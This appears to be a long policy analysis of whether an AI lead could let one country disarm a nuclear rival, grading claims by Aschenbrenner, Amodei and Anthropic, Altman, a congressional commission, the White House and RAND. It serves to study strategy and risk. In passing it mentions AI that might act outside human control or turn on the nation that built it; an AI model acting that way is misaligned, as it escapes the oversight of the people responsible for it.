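The figure of a couple of years comes from assuming that AI compresses a century of military research into a decade. Each calendar year would then bring ten years of progress, so a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 to 30 years of technology. He thinks the American-led coalition was that far ahead of Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. A two-year lead would be at the very top of the range that Anthropic thought possible for 2028.

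By the same arithmetic, a three-month lead equals only two and a half years of technological progress, too little to make an army obsolete. For leads of months, Aschenbrenner instead argues that if AI improves itself very rapidly, a few months could separate systems that roughly match humans from systems that far surpass them. The first superintelligences, he writes, might be enough for a decisive military advantage even before they are widely used.

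The weapons in this version are different too. He mentions hacking that shuts down older militaries, smaller drone swarms that threaten to kill every opposing leader and their families, and engineered diseases that target particular ethnic groups. Only the hacking could disarm a nuclear state, and only if it reached the systems that control the weapons. The other two are threats of terrible punishment, and a state with working nuclear missiles can make the same kind of threat in return. The claim about months is therefore conditional, and much of it is not really about disarming a rival.

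### Iraq, Iran and the early Cold War

The Gulf War is Aschenbrenner's main historical example. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. This is good evidence that a technological lead of a few decades can decide a conventional war.

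But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition never had to disarm a nuclear power. The closest comparison is the hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, which were conventional. Iraq fired nearly 90 of them, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Coalition aircraft searched for the launchers throughout the war, but the US Air Force's own survey afterwards found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed any. The war is meant to show how decisive a lead can be, yet it includes a failure at one of the tasks on Aschenbrenner's list. He could fairly reply that sensors have improved enormously since 1991.

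Aschenbrenner's example for missile defence is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel, the United States and their allies reported stopping 99 per cent of about 300 missiles and drones. More than half were slow drones, and all were conventional. The few that got through did little damage, but three nuclear warheads, or 1 per cent of 300, could have destroyed Tel Aviv, Haifa and Jerusalem. The same success rate against China's 600 warheads would let six through. In October 2024, Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles and no drones, and at least two dozen appear to have got through. His plan is to have vastly more interceptors than Israel had, and the Iranian attacks are little evidence of whether that would work.

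In the interview he added the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, in which a few hundred men with a modest technological edge toppled an empire. Disease and large numbers of local allies also helped the Spanish, and the Aztecs had no way to attack Spain in return.

The early Cold War would have been a better comparison, because the weaker side was acquiring nuclear weapons. Pimpale writes that from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers wanted a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. President Eisenhower refused, saying there weren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets. The opportunity ended as the Soviets built bombers and then long-range missiles.

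*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines that the United States had acquired fully developed intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, while the Soviets still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. Both sides would have been strongly tempted to strike first. In reality, technology advanced slowly enough for each side to protect its deterrent in time, but automated military research might make it advance too fast for that. This comparison supports Aschenbrenner better than the Iraq comparison does, because it shows how a very fast advance in technology could catch a nuclear power unprepared. It also suggests that a state with such an advantage may decide not to use it.

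### What the claim adds to his strategy

Without the disarming claim, Aschenbrenner's case for racing would be much weaker. A country that lost the race but kept its second-strike capability would probably lose influence, trade and perhaps a war in the Pacific, but it could still deter an invasion. Leadership in AI would then be like leadership in stealth, which he thinks is highly desirable but not strictly necessary. He writes that "the United States must win" because he thinks American nuclear weapons would not protect the country if it lost the race. In the next chapter, *IV. The Project*, he makes the same claim with the United States as the target, warning that stealthy drone swarms could launch a pre-emptive strike on the American deterrent.

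The claim also supports the deal Aschenbrenner wants to offer China. He wants the democracies to build a healthy lead, perhaps two years, and propose the deal once it is clear that they will win. They would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and a regime to stop the technology from spreading. He told Patel that the terms might include a limit on China's share of computing power, which AI systems would help enforce. He expects China to accept because it will know that it cannot win and has no other option.

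A China with a working deterrent could refuse the deal. It might lose a lot of trade and influence, but nobody could safely force it to let foreigners limit its computing power. If its missiles were useless, refusing would be far more dangerous. But the ability to disarm China would make the leader's promises less believable as well as its threats more so, because it could break its word whenever it liked, and the AI systems enforcing the deal would presumably be its own. Patel briefly raised this problem. Aschenbrenner answered that AIs would help to enforce the agreement, and they moved on.

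If Beijing did believe the promise, it would probably prefer this offer to Amodei's, because Aschenbrenner would leave the Chinese Communist Party alone, whereas Amodei hopes to get around its censors.

The American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s gives some idea of how a rival might respond to such an offer. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Two years later the Soviets blockaded West Berlin, when only the United States had the bomb. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even "wonder-weapons", such as a cyberattack that disarms an enemy completely, would not remove all the obstacles to turning military power into political results. The advantage Aschenbrenner describes would be larger than Truman's, since the United States had few bombs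 in 1948, but it might not get China to negotiate on its own.

Aschenbrenner doesn't propose a nuclear first strike. He wants the advantage so that the leader can offer a deal, and he worries in a footnote that other countries will be tempted to strike first. Some readers still thought his argument allowed for a nuclear attack. *The AI guys meet national security*, a critical essay from June 2024, remarked that if the winner of the race is immune to nuclear attack, this presumably "rules in a first strike".

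### Why he thinks a treaty would fail

The disarming claim also lies behind Aschenbrenner's rejection of an arms control treaty for AI. In a footnote he argues that the nuclear agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so cheating gained little. He told Patel that if both sides have 10,000 warheads and one secretly builds another 10,000, each can still destroy the other, but if both have none, a single secret bomb is decisive. He also argues in the footnote that the naval and other arms limits after the First World War made things less stable because technology was moving fast. In the interview he added that Germany could overturn the balance in the air by rapidly building the Luftwaffe, because its neighbours had let their forces shrink.

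Aschenbrenner compares an agreement on superintelligence to a world without nuclear weapons. He thinks a country that secretly raced ahead for a few months would gain a decisive advantage, so no country could trust the others to keep the agreement. "If we can get three months ahead, we win," he told Patel.

The reasoning is sound if a lead of a few months is enough, but this is the part of the claim Aschenbrenner is least sure of. In the essay he calls it only "plausible" that such a lead could be decisive. If it takes two years, a cheat would have to race undetected for most of that time, because the other side could catch up once it noticed. Patel pointed out that large data centres are visible from space, that their power use gives them away, and that unlike missile submarines they cannot hide or move. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, likewise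 judges that an intelligence explosion lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. Aschenbrenner replied to Patel that the data centres would be vulnerable to attack, which makes cheating riskier and the world more dangerous.

Nuclear weapons would also make an AI treaty more stable if deterrence survived. A country that cheated would gain better AI but still could not safely attack, just as a superpower with 10,000 warheads could not safely attack after building 10,000 more. AI arms control resembles a world with no nuclear weapons only if AI can defeat those weapons. Aschenbrenner therefore needs the claim that the leader could disarm a nuclear rival both to reject treaties and to make his offer to China.

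### Futerman's objection

Gideon Futerman, a researcher on existential risk, argued in 2024 that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the danger he described. He started from securitisation, a theory in international relations which holds that a threat becomes a matter of national security only when leaders and experts persuade people that it endangers their survival. The public then accepts measures it would otherwise reject. In Futerman's example, a country might well bomb a missile site that had killed five of its citizens, but it would seem mad to bomb a neighbour's coal plant because the pollution kills ten of them a year.

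Futerman relied heavily on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied how great powers have dealt with threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. Sears found that they usually failed when leaders treated the threat as a contest between nations instead of a danger to everyone. Futerman thought Aschenbrenner was pushing AI the same way. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". He also complained that Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause in AI development almost without argument. Aschenbrenner's reasoning was circular, since he argued that the race made a pause impossible and that America had to race because a pause was impossible.

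Futerman argued that if China understands that superintelligence could break nuclear deterrence, it has reason to act before the United States gets there, and the United States could hardly hide a project on the scale Aschenbrenner expects. If China doesn't understand this, it isn't racing, and the United States has much less reason to race. Futerman thought that a shared fear of losing deterrence might bring the two countries together. The Baruch Plan failed partly because the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither side would have to give up something it already has.

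Aschenbrenner's best reply is that he is mostly making predictions. In *IV. The Project*, he describes his main claim, that the government will take charge of superintelligence by about 2027 or 2028, as "not normative, but descriptive". He also told Patel that much of the series was "primarily descriptive". If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, generals in Washington and Beijing would work this out on their own. A warning in 2024 would at least give governments more time to prepare.

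This answers part of the objection. Futerman's plan depends on both countries watching each other closely enough to catch a secret project, with force as the implied penalty, and he doesn't show that they could watch that closely. But "the United States must win" is a recommendation, not a prediction. Aschenbrenner also told Patel that he probably wouldn't discuss these things in public if American labs were secure, because he wouldn't want to wake up the Chinese government any further. He evidently thinks that what people say about AI can affect how governments act.

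The reply is also much stronger if the disarming claim is true. If the claim is false, generals might never come to believe it on their own, and a persuasive essay could start a race for an advantage that doesn't exist.

### Who else makes the argument

Between 2024 and 2026, very few other authors seem to have argued for racing on the grounds that the leader could disarm a nuclear rival. The closest is Zweibelson (2026). His article for Marine Corps University Press, *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, says that the first nation to reach AGI may gain an advantage that "no collection of nuclear or conventional weaponry may be capable of deterring". He wants the "Free World" to win, keep its AI secret and restrict China's access to chips. He also adopts Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of three to six months might be too short and that one or two years might be enough.

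Zweibelson hedges that sentence with "may", but elsewhere he writes without qualification that nobody could build defences against superintelligence. He cites Aschenbrenner throughout, so his agreement is weak evidence that anyone reached the claim independently. He says little about finding submarines and is more interested in what he calls phantasmal war, in which AI floods a society with convincing falsehoods until its people can no longer tell what is real. In one of his fictional scenarios, 80 per cent of Taiwan's population suddenly stops wanting to resist China. Such an attack might stop a government from retaliating even if all its missiles still worked, a possibility Aschenbrenner doesn't discuss. But Zweibelson fears victory almost as much as defeat, because he thinks the winner's own AGI might turn on it.

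Other writers accept much of the premise but treat it as a warning. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leader could then quickly build what it needs for a disarming strike, while a weaker rival struggled to build countermeasures. Global Security Review's *The AI Revolution's Outsized Impact on Deterrence* imagines China, only just behind in the AI race, using AI to plan a perfect surprise attack that incapacitates the United States. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, grants in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that sufficiently strong AI could presumably upend nuclear deterrence.

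Goldstein and Salib argued in Lawfare in March 2025 that nuclear deterrence is still the most important element of the race, and that AGI itself matters less than most commentators think.

*Nuclear fallacy*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, agrees with Aschenbrenner that AGI would end mutual deterrence, because the winner would take everything. It concludes that racing is therefore disastrous, since each side would rush out an unsafe system for fear that the other would get there first, even if both knew it might kill everyone. Aschenbrenner fears the same thing, but his answer, like Amodei's, is to get so far ahead that there is no close race.

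## What does Anthropic say about rival nuclear weapons?

Amodei and Anthropic have published very little about whether AI could defeat nuclear weapons. The main passage is a paragraph and two footnotes in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where Amodei writes only that he can't rule it out and describes it as something an autocracy might do to the democracies. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thought that the leader in AI probably could disarm a nuclear rival, and he wanted America to be that leader.

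### Why Amodei won't rely on deterrence

In the January 2026 essay, Amodei imagines one country's military controlling powerful AI while other countries have nothing like it. He finds it hard to see how the others could defend themselves, and compares the situation to a war between humans and mice. He later considers the objection that some people might trust the nuclear deterrent to stop an aggressor with an army of AI-controlled drones, because the victim could always threaten a nuclear response.

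He replies that he is "not totally sure" the deterrent would hold against an opponent with powerful AI, which might find ways to:

- detect and strike nuclear submarines
- run influence operations against the people who operate nuclear weapons infrastructure
- hack the satellites that detect nuclear launches.

The influence operations would presumably persuade, deceive or frighten the operators into not firing. Amodei may mean something much stronger than ordinary propaganda, because elsewhere in the essay he suggests that AI models embedded in people's lives for months or years could "essentially" brainwash many of them. A government that lost its warning satellites might not launch its silo missiles in time.

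It is doubtful that any one of these three methods would be enough against the United States, though Amodei joins them with "or", as if one might be. An attacker who sank every American submarine would still face the missiles in silos, and one who blinded the satellites would still face the submarines. Influence operations could in theory stop every launch, but they would have to work on nearly everyone involved. A combination would be much more dangerous, and an AI that could do one of these things might well be able to do the others.

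He seems to have had the American arsenal in mind. He leaves out mobile launchers, which China and Russia depend on and the United States doesn't have. He also leaves out missile defence, which was on Aschenbrenner's list.

This version of the disarming claim is conditional. Amodei says the methods are possible, then adds "Maybe these things aren't feasible" and allows that the deterrent may still work. Near the start of the essay he warns that he doesn't mean to communicate certainty, or even likelihood, about any of the dangers he describes. He bases his conclusion on the stakes, which he thinks are too high to take the risk.

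An argument from high stakes can work even if the chance that deterrence will fail is modest. It is a good reason not to rely on nuclear weapons alone, which the United States has never done, but a weaker reason to seek superiority in AI, because that also has serious risks. Amodei admits one of them near the end of the essay, where he writes that building AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian countries.

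### Getting around weapons that still work

Amodei gives two more reasons for doubting the deterrent that don't involve disarming anyone. An aggressor might take over a country using only AI surveillance and propaganda, leaving no clear moment when a nuclear response would be appropriate. Or, he writes in a footnote, an attacker might "call our bluff". He isn't sure that a democracy would use nuclear weapons to stop a drone swarm, even one with a substantial chance of conquering it. He suggests that such swarms might fall between conventional and nuclear attacks in severity.

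Nuclear strategists have long recognized that some nuclear threats may be bluffs. A government that answers drones with nuclear weapons invites nuclear retaliation, so its threat to do so may not be believable. This is a serious worry for Taiwan and other countries that would rely on an American threat, but it is less convincing for the American homeland. According to Winter-Levy, nuclear threats are most believable when a state's territory or government is at stake, and a government facing conquest has little left to lose by carrying them out.

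The slow takeover is harder to assess because Amodei gives it a single sentence. Propaganda can cross borders easily, but he doesn't explain how a foreign government would go from influencing a population to ruling it.

These arguments also apply to China. If an American president might hesitate to use nuclear weapons against a Chinese drone swarm, a Chinese leader might hesitate to use them against an American one. China's leaders might also see the plan to get AI past their censors and to dissidents as the kind of slow takeover Amodei describes.

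### If China could do it, so could the coalition

Amodei ranks the actors he fears most by severity, with the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with strong AI second. He worries that democracies will turn AI against their own people, but he doesn't discuss what they might do to China's nuclear weapons. Soon after questioning the nuclear deterrent, he recommends that the United States and its allies achieve "predominance in powerful AI".

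His reasoning applies to any country that leads in AI, the United States as much as China. He considers the objection that countries could defend themselves against AI-powered drones, hacking and propaganda, and answers that they could do so only with comparably powerful AI. In a footnote he adds that if one country has the most powerful AI in the world, others won't be able to protect their computer systems, even if attack and defence are evenly matched in principle.

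Chip controls are supposed to keep China from having comparable AI for a few years. If Amodei is right about defences, the controls would also keep China from protecting its nuclear forces against AI during those years. The entente strategy would then put China in the position that he fears for the democracies.

The disarming claim may be true for only one side. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, and analysts generally think its submarines are noisier. An open society may be easier to influence than a closed one, which would help China. But on balance these differences suggest that it would be easier for the United States to disarm China than the reverse.

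Amodei also addresses his practical advice only to democracies. In another footnote he writes that those with nuclear weapons should make their deterrents more robust against powerful AI, although nobody yet knows which defences, if any, will work. This is sensible, and a country can make its missiles safer without threatening anyone else. But he doesn't suggest that China should do the same, or that the two sides might agree to leave each other's deterrents alone. Someone mainly concerned with nuclear stability probably would have, because a government that trusts its own missiles has less reason to panic in a crisis.

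It would be unfair to conclude from this that Amodei wants to disarm China. He was answering people who think nuclear weapons make an AI-armed autocracy much less dangerous, and he didn't need to consider whether democracies could use AI to defeat an autocracy's nuclear weapons. Pointing out a weakness in one's own defences is poor evidence of a plan to exploit the same weakness in someone else's. He proposes containing autocracies and limiting their use of AI for repression, which doesn't obviously require defeating their missiles. The United States contained a nuclear-armed Soviet Union for four decades.

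The passage shows that by January 2026 Amodei took seriously enough to plan around the possibility that whoever leads in AI might be able to overcome nuclear deterrence. He also thinks the democracies should lead. Whatever he intends, a Chinese official could easily conclude from these two views that a democratic lead in AI might threaten China's nuclear deterrent.

### What he has said in interviews

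In early 2025, about a year before the essay, Amodei told ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider that American companies could rent AI to Chinese customers for peaceful purposes such as developing drugs, while blocking dangerous requests. His examples were making a hydrogen bomb, research on orbital weapons, and "how to find and target nuclear submarines". So he already thought that AI might become useful for hunting submarines, and he wanted to keep that help from China. He didn't say whether American intelligence agencies, which he thinks Anthropic should supply, should be able to ask the same question.

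He also told Schneider that the plan wasn't simply to crush America's adversaries, adding "I don't think that would even work." He expected the American lead to be two years at most, and wanted to use it to negotiate international rules for AI from a position of strength. This comes close to setting aside the disarming claim. But he didn't explain why crushing an adversary would fail, and he may have been thinking of the short lead rather than China's missiles.

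In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked Amodei why the United States and China shouldn't both have a country of geniuses in a datacenter. Amodei first raised the possibility of a situation like nuclear weapons but more dangerous, where either side could easily destroy everything. He then said that deterrence keeps the nuclear balance stable, whereas two countries with powerful AI might disagree about which of them would win. According to him, a fight would be much more likely if each thought it had a 90 per cent chance of winning.

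Scholars of war call this mutual optimism. In the essay, Amodei applied the same idea to nuclear weapons, warning that "differing assessments" of whether deterrence still works could be destabilising. If American generals believed AI could track every Chinese submarine, while Chinese generals believed their submarines were still hidden, each side might expect the other to back down in a crisis over Taiwan. If neither did, nuclear war could follow, whoever was right about the submarines.

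Amodei used the idea of mutual optimism to argue against letting China catch up, but in the example an American lead causes the disagreement. Even when one side has a clear lead in AI, the two sides may still disagree about what that lead can do, especially when nobody has tested it against real nuclear forces.

Later he told Patel that AI progress would pass certain important points, which countries would reach at different times. One was the point at which governments could no longer be certain of nuclear deterrence. He asked himself whether the deterrent would still be stable in a world with AI and answered "I don't know". Another was dominance in hacking, where the leader could see into every computer system unless the other side had an equivalent defence. He expected one country or coalition to gain a large security advantage in some such way before the others. People would then understand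 that the world had changed, and some kind of negotiation about the new order would follow. He wanted liberal democracy to have "a strong hand" in it.

Here Amodei came closest to connecting his doubts about deterrence with his hopes for the coalition. If losing confidence in nuclear deterrence is one of the points a coalition might reach before its rivals, then China's doubts about its own missiles would strengthen the democracies' bargaining position. He didn't draw this conclusion, and he may have been thinking mainly of hacking. But the conclusion resembles Aschenbrenner's plan to gain an advantage first and then offer a deal, with much less confidence about what the advantage would be. The claim is still conditional, though unlike in the essay, either side could gain the advantage.

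Amodei also told Patel that he wasn't advocating that the leader simply announce it was in charge. He said that the other side would always be catching up, that the leader wouldn't be willing to take some extreme actions, and that taking complete control would be wrong. Patel pointed to the essay's suggestion that people may no longer be able to accept autocracy, which sounded to him like a demand that the Chinese Communist Party cease to exist. Amodei answered that he had been exploring this view, not necessarily endorsing it. If democracies committed themselves to overthrowing every authoritarian government, he said, those governments would "take a bunch of actions now that could lead to instability".

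That is good evidence that he doesn't want a showdown. It also shows that he understands how threatened governments behave. They would presumably behave much the same way if they thought the democracies were about to overcome their nuclear deterrents.

### Grading the other texts

In most of their other writing, Amodei and Anthropic discuss military superiority without mentioning that their main rival has nuclear weapons. "None" in the table means that the passage would still make sense if the rival could destroy the coalition's largest cities, but does not explicitly accept that deterrence will hold.

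| Text | Passage | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | The coalition achieves "robust military superiority" | None |
| *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, January 2025 | The United States and its allies may take a long-lasting lead | None |
| Schneider interview, early 2025 | Block Chinese users who ask how to target nuclear submarines | Conditional |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | Countries without powerful AI would be like mice fighting humans | Implied |
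| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | Powerful AI might defeat the nuclear deterrent | Conditional |
| Patel interview, February 2026 | Deterrence may stop being certain at some level of AI | Conditional |
| *2028*, May 2026 | An overwhelming AI advantage deters aggression | None |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026 | A three-year lead could be like Marines facing swordsmen | Implied |
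| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | China could "militarily dominate democracies" | None, narrowly |

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the entente plan's nuclear reference is to Atoms for Peace, a model for sharing technology. The plan also calls for "robust military superiority", which describes America's position towards Russia since 1991 quite well, even though Russia has kept its nuclear missiles. The DeepSeek essay is about chips, industry and who leads the world, and a country can lead the world without being able to disarm its rivals.

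Amodei made a stronger claim in March 2025, in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an event at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy think tank. He said that whoever establishes dominance in AI "will have military and economic dominance everywhere". Everywhere includes Moscow and Beijing, which the United States doesn't dominate now despite having stronger armed forces, so the claim implies that AI would overcome their nuclear weapons. But the remark was unscripted and came in an answer about chip exports, so it deserves less weight than his essays.

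At the same event he discussed limits on AI in a country's own nuclear forces. He thought nobody wanted AI systems to be able to fire nuclear weapons without a human involved, which he called the plot of *Dr. Strangelove*, the 1964 film in which an automatic device ends the world. This limit doesn't protect a rival's weapons. It is also in slight tension with his later worry about influence operations, because an enemy would try to influence the same people who would prevent an accidental launch.

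In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic described a future in which America's "overwhelming AI advantage is a powerful deterrent to aggression". This doesn't imply that America could disarm China's nuclear forces, because better drones and cyber defences could discourage an attack on Taiwan whether or not China's missiles worked. The paper mentions nuclear weapons only among the things people might misuse AI to build. Anthropic's view that the contest has no finish line also fits better with a world where deterrence holds, since disarming its only serious rival would bring a country to something very like a finish line.

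A month later, Amodei wrote that AI is "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so", because all future strategy will have to take shape around it. This compares their importance and doesn't mean that AI can defeat nuclear weapons. The history of nuclear weapons is also discouraging for anyone who wants a lasting lead, because the American monopoly lasted only from 1945 to 1949. After that, nuclear weapons changed world politics mainly by making war between the great powers too dangerous, because more than one of them had the bomb.

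The comparison between Marines and medieval swordsmen, in the same essay, implies the disarming claim, because swordsmen who could destroy New York would not be at the Marines' mercy. The sentence is about one nation facing another, and Amodei had just called AI the likely "dominant source of military and economic power for any nation". But he wrote that the gap "could be" equivalent to this, and he was comparing armies, so a generous reader might limit the comparison to the battlefield. Five months earlier he had raised the nuclear objection himself and admitted that deterrence might hold, but he didn't repeat that caution here. The comparison also assumes a three-year lead, although he had told Schneider that a lead of more than two years wasn't feasible.

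Whether "militarily dominate democracies", a phrase from the first of Amodei's essays on slowing down, implies overcoming nuclear weapons depends on which democracies he means. China would have to overcome them to dominate the United States, Britain and France, but might not to dominate Taiwan, Japan or Australia. Amodei's example of how China would do it is drones, which suggests conventional war, so it seems fairer to read the phrase as not implying that China would overcome nuclear weapons.

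The follow-up in November was mostly about American legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, listed the follow-up's five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-level access, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. None of these is about the military balance or implies the disarming claim.

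### How would a lead become military superiority?

Some people who worry about AI safety have asked Anthropic to explain the missing steps in the entente strategy. After Amodei proposed it, one of them publicly asked the company how winning the race to AGI would lead to lasting security. The questioner assumed that this would require a robust military advantage, and asked how the winner would get one soon enough, since Amodei himself expects the physical world to slow AI down. The same person asked what would happen if the democracies raced ahead and then learned that they couldn't safely go further, when coordinating with China might be harder by then.

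Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied directly. Amodei's call to slow down in September 2026 partly addresses the question about safety, since it included coordination with authoritarian governments. That month, Bauschard asked again how a marginal advantage in AI models would turn into military domination. He also asked how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

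Anthropic's writing partly answers this question, for example in the discussion of AI-designed drone swarms in Amodei's January essay. Its most specific statement about speed is in the May paper, where Anthropic wrote that when a model gains a new ability in targeting, finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating swarms, its government can deploy it "in weeks, not years". Anthropic also expected AI to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and advanced materials, so that a lead in AI would extend to most military technology.

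A timeline of weeks is plausible for software that runs on computers and weapons a country already has, but not for billions of new drones or for the sensors and ships that a hunt for submarines might need. Brainwashing would also be slow, because Amodei thought it might take months or years of contact. On this account hacking would come first, and an attack on launch-warning satellites is the only item on his January list that requires only hacking. A leader in AI might therefore be able to disable a nuclear rival's warning satellites well before it could find the rival's submarines. That would frighten the rival badly without protecting the leader from retaliation.

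## What do other AI companies, US government bodies and policy researchers assume?

Amodei asked whether nuclear deterrence would survive powerful AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published a well-known American call to win the AI race in July 2024, a congressional commission published another that November, and the White House published a third in July 2025. None of them raised Amodei's question or set a goal that depends on defeating a rival's nuclear weapons. Researchers have discussed that possibility more openly, mostly as something to fear.

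The grades are the same as before, with "none" for a passage that doesn't need the disarming claim.

### Altman's coalition

Three months before Amodei popularized the word "entente", Altman proposed something very similar in a Washington Post article titled "Who will control the future of AI?". According to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he wrote that "we need a U.S.-led global coalition" if AI is to benefit as many people as possible. He wanted four things:

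- better protection of American AI models and data against theft
- many more data centres and power plants
- clear rules on exports and foreign investment
- new international institutions to set norms for AI.

Altman's proposal covers much of Amodei's plan, including the chips, the allies and the shared benefits, but not military superiority. In the passages reported by *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Axios and Ma, 2024), the only weapons are the cyberweapons that Altman expected authoritarian governments to build if they took the lead. Cyberweapons could in principle be used against nuclear command and control, but Altman probably had more ordinary attacks in mind, since he listed cyberweapons beside spying on citizens and forcing companies to share user data.

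Two of Sam Altman's remarks sound as if they depend on the claim that AI could disarm rivals, though they probably don't. He wrote that there is "no third option" besides democratic and authoritarian AI. He meant whose AI would spread across the world, so he would probably count it as a win if most other countries used America's AI while a nuclear-armed China kept its own at home, even though that looks very much like a third option. He also recalled Vladimir Putin's prediction that the winner of the AI race will rule the world, to show how ambitious America's rivals are. Putin was speaking to Russian students in 2017, and he added that if Russia led in AI it would share its knowledge, as it does with nuclear technology.

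Altman also repeated his idea of an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries use nuclear materials peacefully. The agency grew out of Atoms for Peace, the programme that Amodei later took as his model. The Soviet Union was a founding member and kept its nuclear weapons, so if Altman meant the comparison seriously, he was imagining a world where rivals keep their nuclear weapons but cooperate on some things.

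He stopped short of writing that deterrence would hold, so the grade is "none" rather than "set aside". The grade applies to the article and not to OpenAI as a whole, which has since published research on what might happen if AI sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security risks of economic ties with China. The first of 32 recommendations in the Commission's November 2024 annual report was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The Commission wanted the Pentagon to help make the project a national priority. It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human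 minds at every task".

The recommendation refers to nuclear weapons only by naming the Manhattan Project. Japan had no nuclear weapons when it surrendered in 1945, so the comparison doesn't show that AGI would force nuclear-armed enemies to surrender, though some readers might take it that way. The Manhattan Project built a new weapon and never had to defeat another country's nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union copied that weapon within a few years, so if AGI followed the same pattern, China would soon have it too.

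The Commission more likely meant a large, urgent government programme, which is how people in Washington usually use the phrase. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, said at the time that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Such a shift is much less than the power to disarm a rival. Britain's early lead in industry made it the world's strongest power, but it still had to bargain with the other great powers.

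The Commission's definition of AGI is ambitious enough to support the claim that AGI could disarm a rival, since a machine better than every human scientist might find a way to detect submarines. The Commission left that argument out of its recommendation, although it would have been a powerful reason for racing. In The Obsolete Newsletter, the journalist Garrison Lovely complained that the Commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

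In February 2025, after the change of government, the Commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, and another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, were still discussing the idea with Axios (2025). Axios reported broad support in both parties for outcompeting China and little interest in regulating AI.

### What the White House means by dominance

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) uses the strongest language. In it, President Trump calls it a national security imperative for the United States to achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged ...". The plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI. According to the plan, as quoted by Asia Times, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits".

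The White House wants dominance in AI and expects benefits to follow. Amodei went further at the Council on Foreign Relations that March, saying that whoever dominates AI would have military dominance everywhere. But "dominance" can mean that nobody is able to resist, and a nuclear-armed rival can resist unless someone disarms it. Dominating a technology doesn't always do that. American companies have dominated the market for computer operating systems for decades without disabling China's missiles.

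The White House also compared the contest to the space race, which it says America won. But when American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in long-range missiles, and Americans were still at least as vulnerable as before. If the AI race ends the same way, the United States will have prestige, customers and some better weapons, but China will still have its deterrent.

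This passage also belongs in the "none" category, because the White House expected military benefits too and put no limit on them. Without that expectation, the word "technological" would seem to limit the promised superiority to a field where deterrence doesn't matter, and the passage would belong in "set aside."

The White House's goal of having the largest AI "ecosystem" is also an odd one for anyone who believes that the first country to reach superintelligence could disarm the rest. The size of the ecosystem depends on how many people and companies build on American AI, but someone with that belief would care most about reaching superintelligence first, even if the system had few customers. The White House plan contains over 90 actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in diplomacy and security.

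### RAND's wonder weapon

In March 2025 a witness told a Senate subcommittee about something closer to the disarming claim. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, based his testimony on a paper that he and his RAND colleague Joel Predd had published the month before. He advised senators to prepare for five problems:

1. AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive "wonder weapon".
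2. It might shift the balance of power more gradually, as armed forces adopt it at scale.
3. It might help people without expertise to build dangerous weapons.
4. It might act independently, outside human control.
5. The race to build it might cause instability, even before anyone succeeds.

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is an AI so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyber defences that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike". He adapted the phrase from nuclear strategy, but in his version the enemy loses only the ability to retaliate with a cyberattack. It would still have its missiles unless the attack also reached the systems that control them, which Mitre didn't claim. He expected the weapon to upset the military balance in "key theaters", which suggests regional wars.

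The second problem sounds less dramatic but is closer to nuclear deterrence. Mitre listed the contest between "hiders versus finders" among the things that AGI could upend. A large shift towards the finders could threaten missile submarines and mobile launchers, but it could also threaten tanks, ships and command posts, and he didn't single out nuclear forces. On a strict reading, neither passage contains the disarming claim, even conditionally, so both are classed as "none". The first is a close call because of the word "decisive".

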